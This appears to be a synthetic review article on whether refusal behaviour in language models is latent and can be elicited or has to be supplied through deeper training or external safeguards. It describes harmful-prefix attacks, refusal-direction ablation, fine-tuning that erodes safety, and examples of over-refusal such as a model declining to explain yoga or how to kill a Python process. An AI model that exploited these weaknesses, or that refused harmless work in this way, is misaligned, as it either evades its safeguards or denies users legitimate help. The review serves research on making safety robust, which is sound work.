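# Whether safety behaviours already present in language models can be elicited and made robust

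## What safety behaviour in a language model is and where it comes from

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. *Safety behaviour* is whatever a model does to avoid causing harm. Researchers most often measure it by testing whether the model refuses harmful requests.

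Many models can recognise a harmful request but still carry it out. Some researchers conclude that the desired behaviour is already *latent* in such models, meaning that the model can produce it but doesn't by default, and that training only has to bring it out. Others think the models lack something that developers have to add. Judging between these views requires knowing roughly how a model comes to refuse requests.

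### From text prediction to an assistant

Training starts with a very large amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a *base model*. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. At this stage, the developer has not yet trained the model to be helpful or to refuse requests.

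The text used to train a base model can include answers written by earlier chatbots. DeepSeek-AI found answers from OpenAI's models in some of its web pages, so its base model may have picked up some chatbot habits from them. Other developers add such material on purpose. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with fully public training data, trained in part through a 100-billion-token "midtraining" stage that includes instructions and written-out reasoning. Safety behaviour in a recent base model could therefore come from ordinary human writing or from the output of earlier assistants.

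*Post-training* is all the training that follows text prediction, and it usually has three parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce demonstrations, each a request with a good response. In preference training, it sees two responses to the same request and learns to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer is often a second model trained on human judgements. Developers can train for safety in any of the three parts. Ettinger and colleagues used 2.27 million prompts for the demonstrations that trained their smaller reasoning model, and about 90,000 of those prompts (4%) came from three safety collections. DeepSeek-AI trained a separate safety scorer on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

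A *reasoning model* writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek-AI trained its first, R1-Zero, directly from a base model on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. Each attempt received a reward r for a correct answer in the right format, with no account taken of harm. Training then raised or lowered that attempt's probability according to (r − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Accuracy on a competition for strong school mathematicians rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For the finished model, R1, the company added training on demonstrations and a final round of reinforcement learning that also scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

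A cheaper way to get a reasoning model is *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the output of a stronger one. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on R1's output, without using reinforcement learning on the small models. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) puts the number of examples at about 800,000 for the Qwen versions. Distillation passes on the habit of reasoning but doesn't reliably pass on safety. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that simple distillation systematically weakened safety. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that one of the distilled R1 models, with 7 billion weights, gave harmful answers to 66.0% of the harmful requests in a standard test. Much of the research on eliciting safety starts from distilled models like these.

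### One harmful request, three models

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, asked the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model "How do I commit a massacre?" eight times. The model had not had any post-training, yet it refused every time, using the stock phrases of a chatbot.

Across 200 unsafe prompts, a base model tested by Wang and colleagues refused 56.3% of the time, gave a harmful response 27.3% of the time, and otherwise did neither. A base model has no settled policy on harmful questions because it continues text, and both a refusal and a set of instructions are plausible continuations. A small change to the text can make one of them more likely. When the researchers fixed the first words of the response as an apology, refusals rose to 99.4% and harmful responses fell to 0.1%. But the model also refused 89.1% of harmless requests,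 up from 5.5%, including one asking how to stop a Python program.

A chat model built on the same base almost always declines to answer the same question, because post-training has made refusal by far the most likely continuation. On HarmBench, a set of 320 harmful requests, Ettinger and colleagues' chat model avoided a harmful answer 94.9% of the time.

A reasoning model writes about the question before answering it. Wang and colleagues imitated this by giving the base model the opening of a reasoning trace. The model then wrote that the massacre question was "serious and illegal", and refused. But reasoning first doesn't guarantee a safe answer. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 scored 75.4% on HarmBench, while the chat version, built from the same base model, scored 94.9%. OpenThinker3, a model of similar size trained to imitate reasoning about mathematics, code and science, scored 26.7%.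 These models also differ in their training data, so the gaps can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

### Four things called "safety"

Papers use the one word for at least four different things, and a good part of the dispute comes from sliding between them.

*Recognition* means telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A model may show it when asked whether a request is harmful, in its chain of reasoning, or only in its internal activity. This knowledge alone does not stop the model from complying with a harmful request.

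*Refusal* is a model's tendency to decline a harmful request that is stated plainly. The test in *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) is typical of the literature and consists of 313 unambiguously harmful prompts that a model should refuse.

*Robustness* means that a model still refuses reliably when a harmful request is reworded or disguised, or after further training. A model can lack it even if it refuses almost every request in a test. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) rewrote 647 harmful requests, keeping the intent fixed and varying only how plainly the harm was stated. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 12 of them in the blunt wording and 340 in the indirect wording. A test using only the blunt wording would have found a failure rate under 2%.

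Safety behaviour also includes *good conduct* where refusal isn't the issue. Many questions have both innocent and dangerous uses, and a plain yes or no is a poor answer to them. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) therefore proposed training models on whether the output is safe rather than whether the request sounds bad. Models that use tools raise a further problem, since they may start to act before writing anything a refusal test would score. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that three previous-generation commercial models made a tool call on 21.3% to 44.1% of harmful requests.

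Most studies measure refusal, some also measure robustness, and few measure anything else. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on attempts to provoke harmful output from models. Of these, 66 reported the share of attempts that succeeded, and three measured whether the model was still useful.

### Attack success rate and over-refusal

The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. Despite the name, many tests make these requests directly, without disguising them. Its counterpart is *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. In an example from *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026), a model should decline "How do I shoot someone?" but answer "Where can I shoot a good photo?" Models that react to the verb "shoot" wrongly refuse the second question.

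Suppose a tester has 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Model A gives harmful answers to 8 of the harmful requests and refuses 6 of the harmless ones, so its attack success rate is 8% and its over-refusal rate is 6%. Model B responds to every request with the same apology, so its attack success rate is 0% and its over-refusal rate is 100%. B would rank above A if the models were compared on attack success rate alone.

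K2-V2, another open model, comes close to Model B. Ettinger and colleagues tested it on WildJailbreak, a set of harmful and harmless prompts written in the style of attacks. It refused 99.6% of the harmful prompts and answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones. It had an ordinary result on a different over-refusal test with plainly worded prompts, so measured over-refusal depends on which harmless requests a tester chooses. A model can also get a perfect refusal score because it is unable to answer. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model without extra training refused 100% of harmful prompts in Hausa, but it was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless ones. It could barely write Hausa, so it couldn't write anything dangerous in it either.

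Measuring attack success also requires someone, or more often a program, to decide which answers are harmful. Wan and colleagues ran eight automatic judges over the same 1,040 responses, and the attack success rate for a given model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One model, asked for fake news, had produced a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, which a judge that only checks for refusal phrases counts as a successful attack. Two of the judges disagreed about which of two models was more vulnerable, but all eight agreed that one of two attacks was far stronger, by at least 58 percentage points. Large differences in attack success rate are therefore probably real, while a gap of a few points between papers may come only from their use of different judges.

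### Looking inside a model and changing it

Refusal rates describe a model's output, but several arguments about latent safety depend on what happens inside the model before it produces that output. Researchers study this with a few standard tools.

Each layer of a language model turns every token of a text into a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to detect some property from these activations, such as whether a request is harmful. The simplest kind needs only averages. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) records activations for 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts and computes r = (h₁ − h₀) / ‖h₁ − h₀‖, where h₁ is the mean for the harmful prompts and h₀ the mean for the harmless ones. This gives a direction r in the space of activations, and how far a new request's activations lie along r provides an estimate of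 whether the request is harmful. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

*Steering* tests whether a model uses a direction in its activations. The researcher adds the direction while the model is running and watches what changes. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made models refuse harmless instructions this way in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that this could be dangerous. In *ablation*, the researcher instead removes a direction or switches off a part of the model. If refusals then drop, the removed direction or part was contributing to them.

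A direction taken from the difference between the averages may mix recognition of harm with refusal, because a chat model both recognises the 450 harmful prompts as harmful and refuses them. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured the two separately in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, and found a cosine of 0.16 between them, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. In that model, at least, recognising a harmful request and moving to refuse it are nearly separate.

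*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. *LoRA* is a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weight matrix W fixed and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to give W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a "rank" (the thin dimension) of 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or under 1%. The dataset can also be small. *Before Retrieval Begins* used a rank-16 LoRA to teach refusal from 80 harmful requests paired with short refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with normal answers. *Benign fine-tuning* uses only harmless data, with no harmful requests or refusals. It can still weaken a model's existing refusals, as *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found for distillation on harmless data.

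### The question in dispute

If a model recognises harm and complies anyway, what should its developer do? Researchers give three answers.

The first approach is to elicit the safety behaviour a model already has, using a cue, an internal change, or light training that adds little new information. Erichson and Dong (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, have a model learn from a frozen copy of itself that is given extra safety instructions. They hope to avoid the "safety tax", the loss of reasoning ability that often follows safety training. *ThinkSafe* (2026) also relies on the model's own safety reasoning, without a stronger teacher. This approach draws on an older idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that post-training mostly teaches a model how to present what it learned from text.

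Others want to train safety in more deeply, citing evidence of "shallow alignment", meaning that ordinary safety training mainly changes the first few words of a response. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added safety reflections to pretraining, and its base model's attack success rate on one test fell from 9.89% to 1.01%. Training safety in this early can also make a model refuse harmless requests. The same paper found that SafeLM, an earlier model with safety in its pretraining, refused to describe a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style because the style was "not appropriate".

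The remaining answer is to place safeguards around the model, such as a monitor that checks each request, instead of relying on the model itself. DeepSeek-AI rated R1's safety as moderate on its own and superior with an external risk control system. Deeper training and outside safeguards both *supply safety from outside* by adding something the model is thought to lack.

A developer can do all three at once, and many do, but the positions predict different results. If safety is latent, a small intervention that adds almost no new information should produce it with little loss of the model's other abilities, and the safe behaviour should extend to requests the intervention didn't cover. If the model lacks something it needs for safety, the same intervention should produce refusals that look right on the test set but fail when the wording changes or someone trains the model further.

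## The case for eliciting safety the model already has

Reasoning models often carry out requests that they would correctly call harmful if asked. In, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *R1-ACT*, built a training method on that contrast. Their argument for eliciting safety has four steps:

1. The model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.
2. When it carries out a harmful request, the usual cause is that it never used this ability while working out its answer.
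3. A small cue that makes the model use the ability also makes it refuse.
4. Training should therefore get the model to use the ability, and need not teach it what harm is.

A language model can probably recognise harm, because it could hardly predict court reports, crime novels and forum moderators' arguments without learning which acts people regard as dangerous or cruel.

The model may still not use what it has learned. Knowledge can sit in someone's memory without guiding their behaviour until something calls it to mind, an idea that In and colleagues borrow from cognitive psychology. For example, you can know that a friend is vegetarian and still order a meat dish for the table. They blame the way developers train reasoning models on hard problems, which teaches a model to restate the task and then solve it without considering whether it should.

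The step about the cue is the most important part of the argument because researchers can test it. An instruction to check for harm does not specify which requests are harmful. If a model given that instruction refuses the harmful requests and still answers the others, it must already have been able to tell them apart.

If the argument is right, developers would need far fewer training examples, because they would only have to trigger a judgement the model can already make rather than teach it for every kind of harm. Lighter training should also do less damage to the model's other abilities. Developers would depend less on human labels and on stronger "teacher" models, which would help whoever has the strongest model, since no stronger teacher exists.

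### From LIMA to a hypothesis about safety

The idea is older than reasoning models. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers, using no reinforcement learning or human preference data. People judged its answers to 300 new prompts at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. It also did better than a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

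Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities from predicting text, and that alignment, their word for training a model to be a good assistant, mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. Their results on dialogue fit the hypothesis. The model could hold a coherent conversation even though the 1,000 examples included no dialogues, and adding just 30, too few to teach conversation from scratch, improved its conversations dramatically.

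*LIMA* contains very little evidence about safety. Only 13 of the training prompts were toxic or malicious. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten of these that had malicious intent. It did worse when the malicious intent was implicit.

The blog post *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* objected that simple fine-tuning or prompting probably can't ensure that a model's answers are harmless. A reader replied that the hypothesis was never about ensuring anything. That's a fair reply, but even if the hypothesis is entirely correct about where a model's knowledge comes from, a model that refuses only six malicious requests out of ten would still be unfit to release.

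*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* went further, dispensing with fine-tuning and getting strong performance from base models by putting examples of good answers in the prompt. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial, meaning whatever a model can gain by restyling its choice of words without changing how it relates one part of a text to another. The study isolated the changes that alignment makes at the last step, when the model selects each token, then gave a model only those changes and compared it with a fully aligned model. The superficial part was large, especially for safety and for avoiding toxic language, while tasks that need reasoning or an understanding of context relied on deeper changes.

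This makes safety look easy to add, but it doesn't show that safety was already latent in the model, because a superficial change can still add something new.

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, applied the idea specifically to safety. They hypothesise that if a model can carry out harmful requests, safety training only has to teach it whether to fulfil or refuse each request. A choice between two options shouldn't need many of the model's units, and Li and Kim found that only about 1.3% to 1.4% were critical to safety.

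Li and Kim's hypothesis supports the claim that a little training is enough. But they think the training *teaches* the model whether to comply or refuse, so the disposition to refuse needn't have been there before. They later became more doubtful about how much a model works out for itself. In *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (2025), they criticise existing methods for presuming that a model will learn to reason about safety implicitly during alignment, and they add an explicit signal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) also connects its findings to the superficial alignment hypothesis, but treats the superficiality as a defect to repair.

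### Selecting a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer an explanation of why a little training might have such a large effect. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and credit the main idea to earlier writers. To predict a novel or a forum thread, a base model has to simulate the people in it, including what they want and how they talk. Such a simulated character is called a *persona*. When a developer gives the model a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", the model continues it by simulating how the Assistant would reply. Post-training elicits and refines that character, and the finished chatbot is still largely a character the model simulates.

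*The persona selection model* also puts this formally. A base model has a probability distribution over possible Assistants, some helpful, some rude, some manipulative. Each training example is evidence about which one is correct. If c is a character, x a request and y the response in the training data, Bayes' rule gives the new distribution:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) × P(y | x, c)

To illustrate Bayes' rule with invented numbers, suppose a base model gives a 20% probability to a careful Assistant, who refuses 90% of harmful requests, and 80% to an obliging one, who refuses 10%. The careful Assistant is nine times as likely to refuse, so a single example of a refusal moves the odds in its favour from 1:4 to 9:4 and raises its probability to 69%. A second refusal raises it to 95%. The careful Assistant's other traits become more likely too, so the elicitation view predicts that the model will start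 refusing kinds of harmful request that the examples never covered.

By the same arithmetic, two examples of the Assistant helping with something harmful would reduce the probability of the careful character from the same initial 20% to 0.3%. If safety is latent in a base model, then harmfulness is too, so a few harmful examples may displace a safe persona that was easy to select.

Some evidence suggests that models reuse characters from pretraining. Marks and colleagues cite the "Assistant Axis", a direction in a chat model's activations that tracks how much the model behaves like an assistant. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for such directions at 17 points during the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and found that they appeared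 early and stayed stable. According to *Story Imprinting* (2026), which reviews this work, directions from those early checkpoints could also steer the finished chat models.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account covers. Researchers who compare base and post-trained models find that most internal features carry over, but some, under 1% of the total in one study, exist only after post-training. These often relate to refusal, which makes it harder to use the persona model to argue that refusal was present before post-training. Marks and colleagues also warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret, in which case researchers would overestimate how common they are.

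One experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that post-training affects more than what the Assistant character says. They wrote a message in which a user offers Claude one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a probability puzzle, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, so the model had to continue the *user's* words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. A preference against the harmful task had therefore affected text written in the user's voice. The selected character's traits may influence everything the model writes, or training may have given the model itself a new preference. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment decides between these explanations.

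Views about what lies behind the Assistant range from a neutral simulator with no aims of its own to a model with alien aims that plays the Assistant only when that serves them. Even on the neutral view, post-training might add something like a content filter that blocks certain outputs whichever character is speaking. The developer would then have added safety rather than elicited what the model already had, although the result might look exactly like a conscientious character.

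They are also careful about the broader idea that post-training only elicits what a model already has. It fits the case of a base model that can write good code but often writes bad code because bad code is a likely continuation. It doesn't fit another result they cite, in which small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn the skill from scratch. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, expresses confidence that personas are an important part of how assistants behave now, but less confidence that this will last as post-training gets longer and more intensive.

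### How R1-ACT works

In and colleagues worked with small reasoning models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. They first checked whether these models could recognise harm, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests from WildJailbreak. One test asked for a yes or no. The other began the model's reasoning with a sentence that had to end in "benign" or "harmful", and compared the probabilities of the two words. The researchers scored the second test by AUC, the chance that a random harmful request gets a higher harm score than a random harmless one. The distilled models performed about as well as ordinary chat models of similar size, though with only 100 requests, the comparison could easily miss a difference of several points.

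Next they added a short instruction before each request, asking the model to decide whether the request was harmful or benign before responding. They tested this on 560 harmful requests from two collections and measured how often the models complied. Average compliance fell from 82.7% to 51.0% for the 8-billion-parameter R1 model and from 80.2% to 54.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

The instruction worked better than SafeChain, an earlier method that fine-tunes a model on 40,000 of R1's own responses after a filter has removed the unsafe ones. An 8-billion-parameter SafeChain model still complied with 72.6% of the harmful requests. According to In and colleagues, the filter changes the content of the responses but not their pattern of reasoning, so the model still goes straight from understanding a problem to solving it. Adding the instruction reduced the SafeChain model's compliance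 to 37.2%.

The effect on reasoning is less clear. The 8-billion model's average on mathematics and coding tests barely changed, from 58.1% to 57.6%, but the 7-billion model's fell from 72.6% to 68.3%. Most of that fall came from a mathematics competition with 30 problems, where it solved eight instead of 13. On the same competition, a SafeChain model solved 14 problems with the instruction and five without it, so the test is too noisy to be good evidence of harm or benefit.

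Since a prompt is unreliable, In and colleagues trained the check into the model. Every example in their training set has three steps. The model restates the problem, assesses whether the request is harmful, and only then reasons towards a solution. They used 900 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. For a harmful request:

- The restatement is the first sentence that a larger R1 model wrote about the request.
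- The assessment is one sentence by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which begins "I think this instruction is" and gives a reason.
- The last step is a fixed sentence to the effect that the request needs no further consideration.

The harmless examples have the same structure, but GPT-4o explains why the request is harmless, and the larger R1 model provides the solution and a full answer. The examples average 171 tokens, compared with 1,052 for SafeChain. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model with a rank-16 LoRA took 90 minutes on a single graphics card.

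Then In and colleagues measured compliance with three sets of harmful requests, over-refusal on harmless requests that sound harmful, and reasoning on the same mathematics and coding tests. Each pair of figures in this table gives the results before and after training.

| Model size (parameters) | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.6% → 9.7% | 1.2% → 52.8% | 36.1% → 36.3% |
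| 7 billion | 79.1% → 17.1% | 0.4% → 30.4% | 72.6% → 69.5% |
| 8 billion | 79.4% → 9.8% | 0.4% → 12.0% | 58.1% → 59.8% |
| 14 billion | 75.1% → 11.1% | 1.6% → 15.6% | 74.4% → 74.6% |

The 8-billion-parameter model had the best result, giving far fewer harmful answers with no loss of reasoning ability. The smallest model did about as well on harmful requests, but only by refusing more than half the harmless ones.

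The trained models still made some crude mistakes. The 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about making and storing chlorine gas because it was framed as educational, and refused to explain how to kill a Python process. It correctly answered a question about buying something to weed a garden, which a model trained with a rival method had refused, apparently because of the word "weed".

That rival, STAR-1, trains models to reason from written safety policies, also with 1,000 examples. With a small Llama model as the judge, R1-ACT had the lower compliance rate at every size, for instance 9.8% against 17.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged whether the responses were unsafe, and on that measure STAR-1 did better at three of the four sizes, with 4.7% against 6.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model. So R1-ACT's results don't establish that activating a model's own judgement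 makes it safer than giving it rules.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Reasoning models already know enough about safety but fail to activate that knowledge, according to In and colleagues. Their results make it very plausible that the models have the knowledge. A thousand short examples could hardly teach a model from nothing what is wrong with hoaxes, poisons and drunk driving, and the trained models refused many requests they had never seen. It is much less certain that the original problem was a failure to activate the knowledge.

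Even when instructed to check for harm, the model still answered about half of the requests, and there are at least three possible explanations. It may have judged those requests harmless, it may have ignored the instruction, or it may have called a request harmful and answered it anyway, which would mean that activating the knowledge isn't enough. Although In and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction falls short, they report only the overall compliance rates. Separating the three explanations would require knowing what the model had concluded about each request before answering it.

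The instruction doesn't tell the model to refuse anything, which supports the elicitation view, since the refusals must come from an existing link between judging a request harmful and declining it. But the model may have treated the instruction as a hint to be cautious, because people seldom ask whether something is harmful unless they want the answer to make a difference. A useful control would first ask the model to consider something unrelated to safety, such as whether the request is about science, to see how much of the effect comes from merely pausing before the answer.

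The instruction may also have made the models refuse harmless requests that sound harmful, which In and colleagues measured for the trained models but not for the prompted ones. This gap matters because some cues produce refusals with little distinction between harmful and harmless requests, like the apology that made Wang and colleagues' base model refuse most harmless requests.

Training also relies on outside help that elicitation should make unnecessary. GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the harmfulness assessments, each with a verdict and a reason, and the requests had already been sorted into harmful and harmless. This help may be very small, since each assessment is a single sentence and the student model could probably have written most of them itself. If so, it would be easy to use the student's own assessments instead, but none of the experiments in *R1-ACT* does this. ThinkSafe does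 work without a stronger teacher.

The results most awkward for In and colleagues' argument come from their own test of which training ingredients mattered. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model first on plain refusals, then with the three-step reasoning, and finally with the 100 harmless examples added.

| Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
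| None | 79.4% | 0.4% | 58.1% |
| Plain refusals | 2.1% | 34.8% | 54.1% |
| Three-step reasoning | 7.8% | 74.8% | 58.7% |
| Three-step reasoning and harmless examples | 9.8% | 12.0% | 59.8% |

Plain refusal training produced the fewest harmful answers, so the harmfulness assessment can't have made the model refuse. It helped by protecting reasoning, and helped much more in the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 55.8% on reasoning after plain refusal training and 69.8% with the three steps.

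More surprisingly, adding the assessment made over-refusal worse. The model refused three-quarters of harmless requests until the researchers added 100 examples in which GPT-4o explained why a request was harmless. If the new format had only elicited an existing ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, the model should have answered the harmless ones without those examples. A model trained only on harmful examples could easily learn to assess every request as harmful. But if that happened here, the training data at least partly determined the assessments, and the model wasn't relying only on an ability it already had.

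In and colleagues end their harmful training examples after the reasoning, with no final answer. They mention this only as a way of saving tokens, but it supports their argument, because the trained model still went on to apologise and say it couldn't help. The harmful examples didn't show it how to word a refusal, and the only hint that one should follow was the statement that the request needed no further consideration. The step from judging a request harmful to refusing it therefore seems to have been in the model already.

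A model can still recognise that a request is harmful without being disposed to refuse it. A base model, for example, can simulate a character who recognises a dangerous request and is delighted to help. The tests on 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests show that the distilled models can tell the two kinds apart. To show a latent disposition to refuse, a test would have to get the model to use this knowledge, without anything else pushing it towards refusal, and find that it then refuses. The short instruction comes closest to such a test, and it made the model refuse well under half of the requests it had been answering.

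In and colleagues also never test their explanation for why the knowledge goes unused, which is that reasoning training favours solving the problem over everything else. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) suggests a different mechanism. In the models studied, the activation direction associated with correct reasoning pointed slightly away from the one associated with refusal. If this explanation is right, training for better reasoning weakens the tendency to refuse, so a cue would have to restore that tendency.

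Finally, a model's latent safety can come from earlier safety training. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models to behave safely, weakened the behaviour with other fine-tuning, and then repeated the safety training. The models became safe much faster the second time, even though their outputs had shown little sign of the first round. Training models to express a particular sentiment produced the same pattern, so the effect isn't limited to safety. A model that learns to refuse from a few examples therefore didn't necessarily get the tendency from ordinary human writing. The base models beneath the distilled R1 models may have read many refusals by earlier chatbots, and a lightweight method like R1-ACT could be reviving behaviour that other developers trained into those chatbots.

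## The case for supplying safety from outside

Training on a thousand short examples can make a model refuse far more harmful requests, but such light training may leave most of its behaviour unchanged. Some researchers conclude that developers should train models for safety earlier or more deeply. Others think a model's own behaviour, however well trained, should never be the only protection, so they add a separate safeguard around the model.

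### Refusals that depend on their first words

The best-known evidence for deeper training comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues. They noticed that refusals usually begin with the same few words. Given 330 harmful instructions, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

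Qi and colleagues then gave base models a similar opening. The Llama 2 base model responded harmfully to 68.6% of the instructions without an opening, but to only 2.1% when its response began "I apologize, but I cannot". For a base model from Google's Gemma family, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A developer could therefore make a model look safe by training only the opening words of its responses.

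To find out whether existing safety training does this, Qi and colleagues compared the chat model with its base model at every token of harmful answers to the same instructions. They measured the difference using the KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token and grows as the probabilities differ. It was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones, a pattern they call *shallow safety alignment*.

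The problem is easy to see if we split a harmful answer h into its first token h₁ and the rest. For a request x:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest | x, h₁)

Training can bring the probability of a harmful response close to zero just by making the model unlikely to begin one, even if the probability that it continues one already begun stays near 1. The Llama 2 chat model's rate of harmful responses was close to zero when it wrote the whole response itself, but rose to 42.1% when the response already contained five tokens of a harmful answer and 57.0% when it contained 40.

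Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse anywhere but at the start of a response. People who write demonstrations don't start explaining how to burgle a house and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, once nearly all of the model's responses begin with a refusal, there are hardly any harmful beginnings for the scorer to penalise.

### Why training settles on the opening

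Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace the problem to a more basic property of language models, their tendency to continue text in the way it has begun. They call this *autoregressive consistency*. Formally, for any small number ε, there is a position t꜀ in the response after which the base model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε.

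This matters because training changes a model little on tokens it already predicts with high probability. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's score is 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 5% and a word near the end 99%, the push is 0.95 for the first word and 0.01 for the later one. Lyu and colleagues prove that beyond t꜀ the gradient of the model's next-token probabilities is smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the weights affect the model's raw scores. They extend the result to preference training and to a series of sufficiently small training steps.

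Real models fit the assumption only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama base models on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful response. The probability the models gave to the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. That is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible, but it means training still pushes on the later tokens with about half the maximum strength. The proof therefore gives a good reason to expect training to change the opening more, but it doesn't fully explain why the later tokens change so little.

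The theory also implies that a response can become harmful partway through. When a short harmful passage interrupted a refusal, chat models from the Llama 2 and Gemma 2 families continued with harmful content in more than 75% of tests, even if the refusal had run for many tokens. Protecting the beginning of a response isn't enough if the model will continue in line with the most recent text.

### Training a model to recover

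Qi and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer, a case missing from ordinary training. They wrote 256 examples, each containing a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model on the refusal alone. Otherwise, they placed the refusal after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also mixed in ordinary requests with the original model's answers to preserve its other behaviour.

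After this training, 40 tokens of harmful text led to a harmful answer 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. The success rate of automatically optimised prompts fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Lyu and colleagues train the model to return to refusing from any point. For each refusal, they try inserting a harmful passage at 32 positions, pick the one where the model is most likely to continue the harmful text rather than resume the refusal, and train it to refuse from there. The table shows the share of the Llama 2 chat model's answers that were harmful after three kinds of further training, using harmful passages of 50 tokens.

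| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Recovery from the start | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Recovery from the worst position | 11.0% | 3.4% |

Training on plain refusals left the model nearly as vulnerable as it could be. Training it to recover from a bad start also helped with interruptions, but much less than training on interruptions did. Each kind of training worked best on the failure it targeted, though the margin varied, so passing one such test is weak evidence that the model will stay safe throughout a response.

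Preference training can also have a stronger effect later in a response if the developer divides it into stages. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged version with the standard one. On its measure of how strongly a model suppresses unsafe text, the average for tokens 20 to 100 was 9.0 with the staged version and 3.3 with the standard one.

### Putting safety into pretraining

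All these repairs start from a model that has already learned from unsafe text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue that starting there is too late, because "alignment is not unlearning". In their view, post-training redirects or suppresses harmful abilities without removing them, and a little more training can bring them back. Related work on *elasticity* finds that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining.

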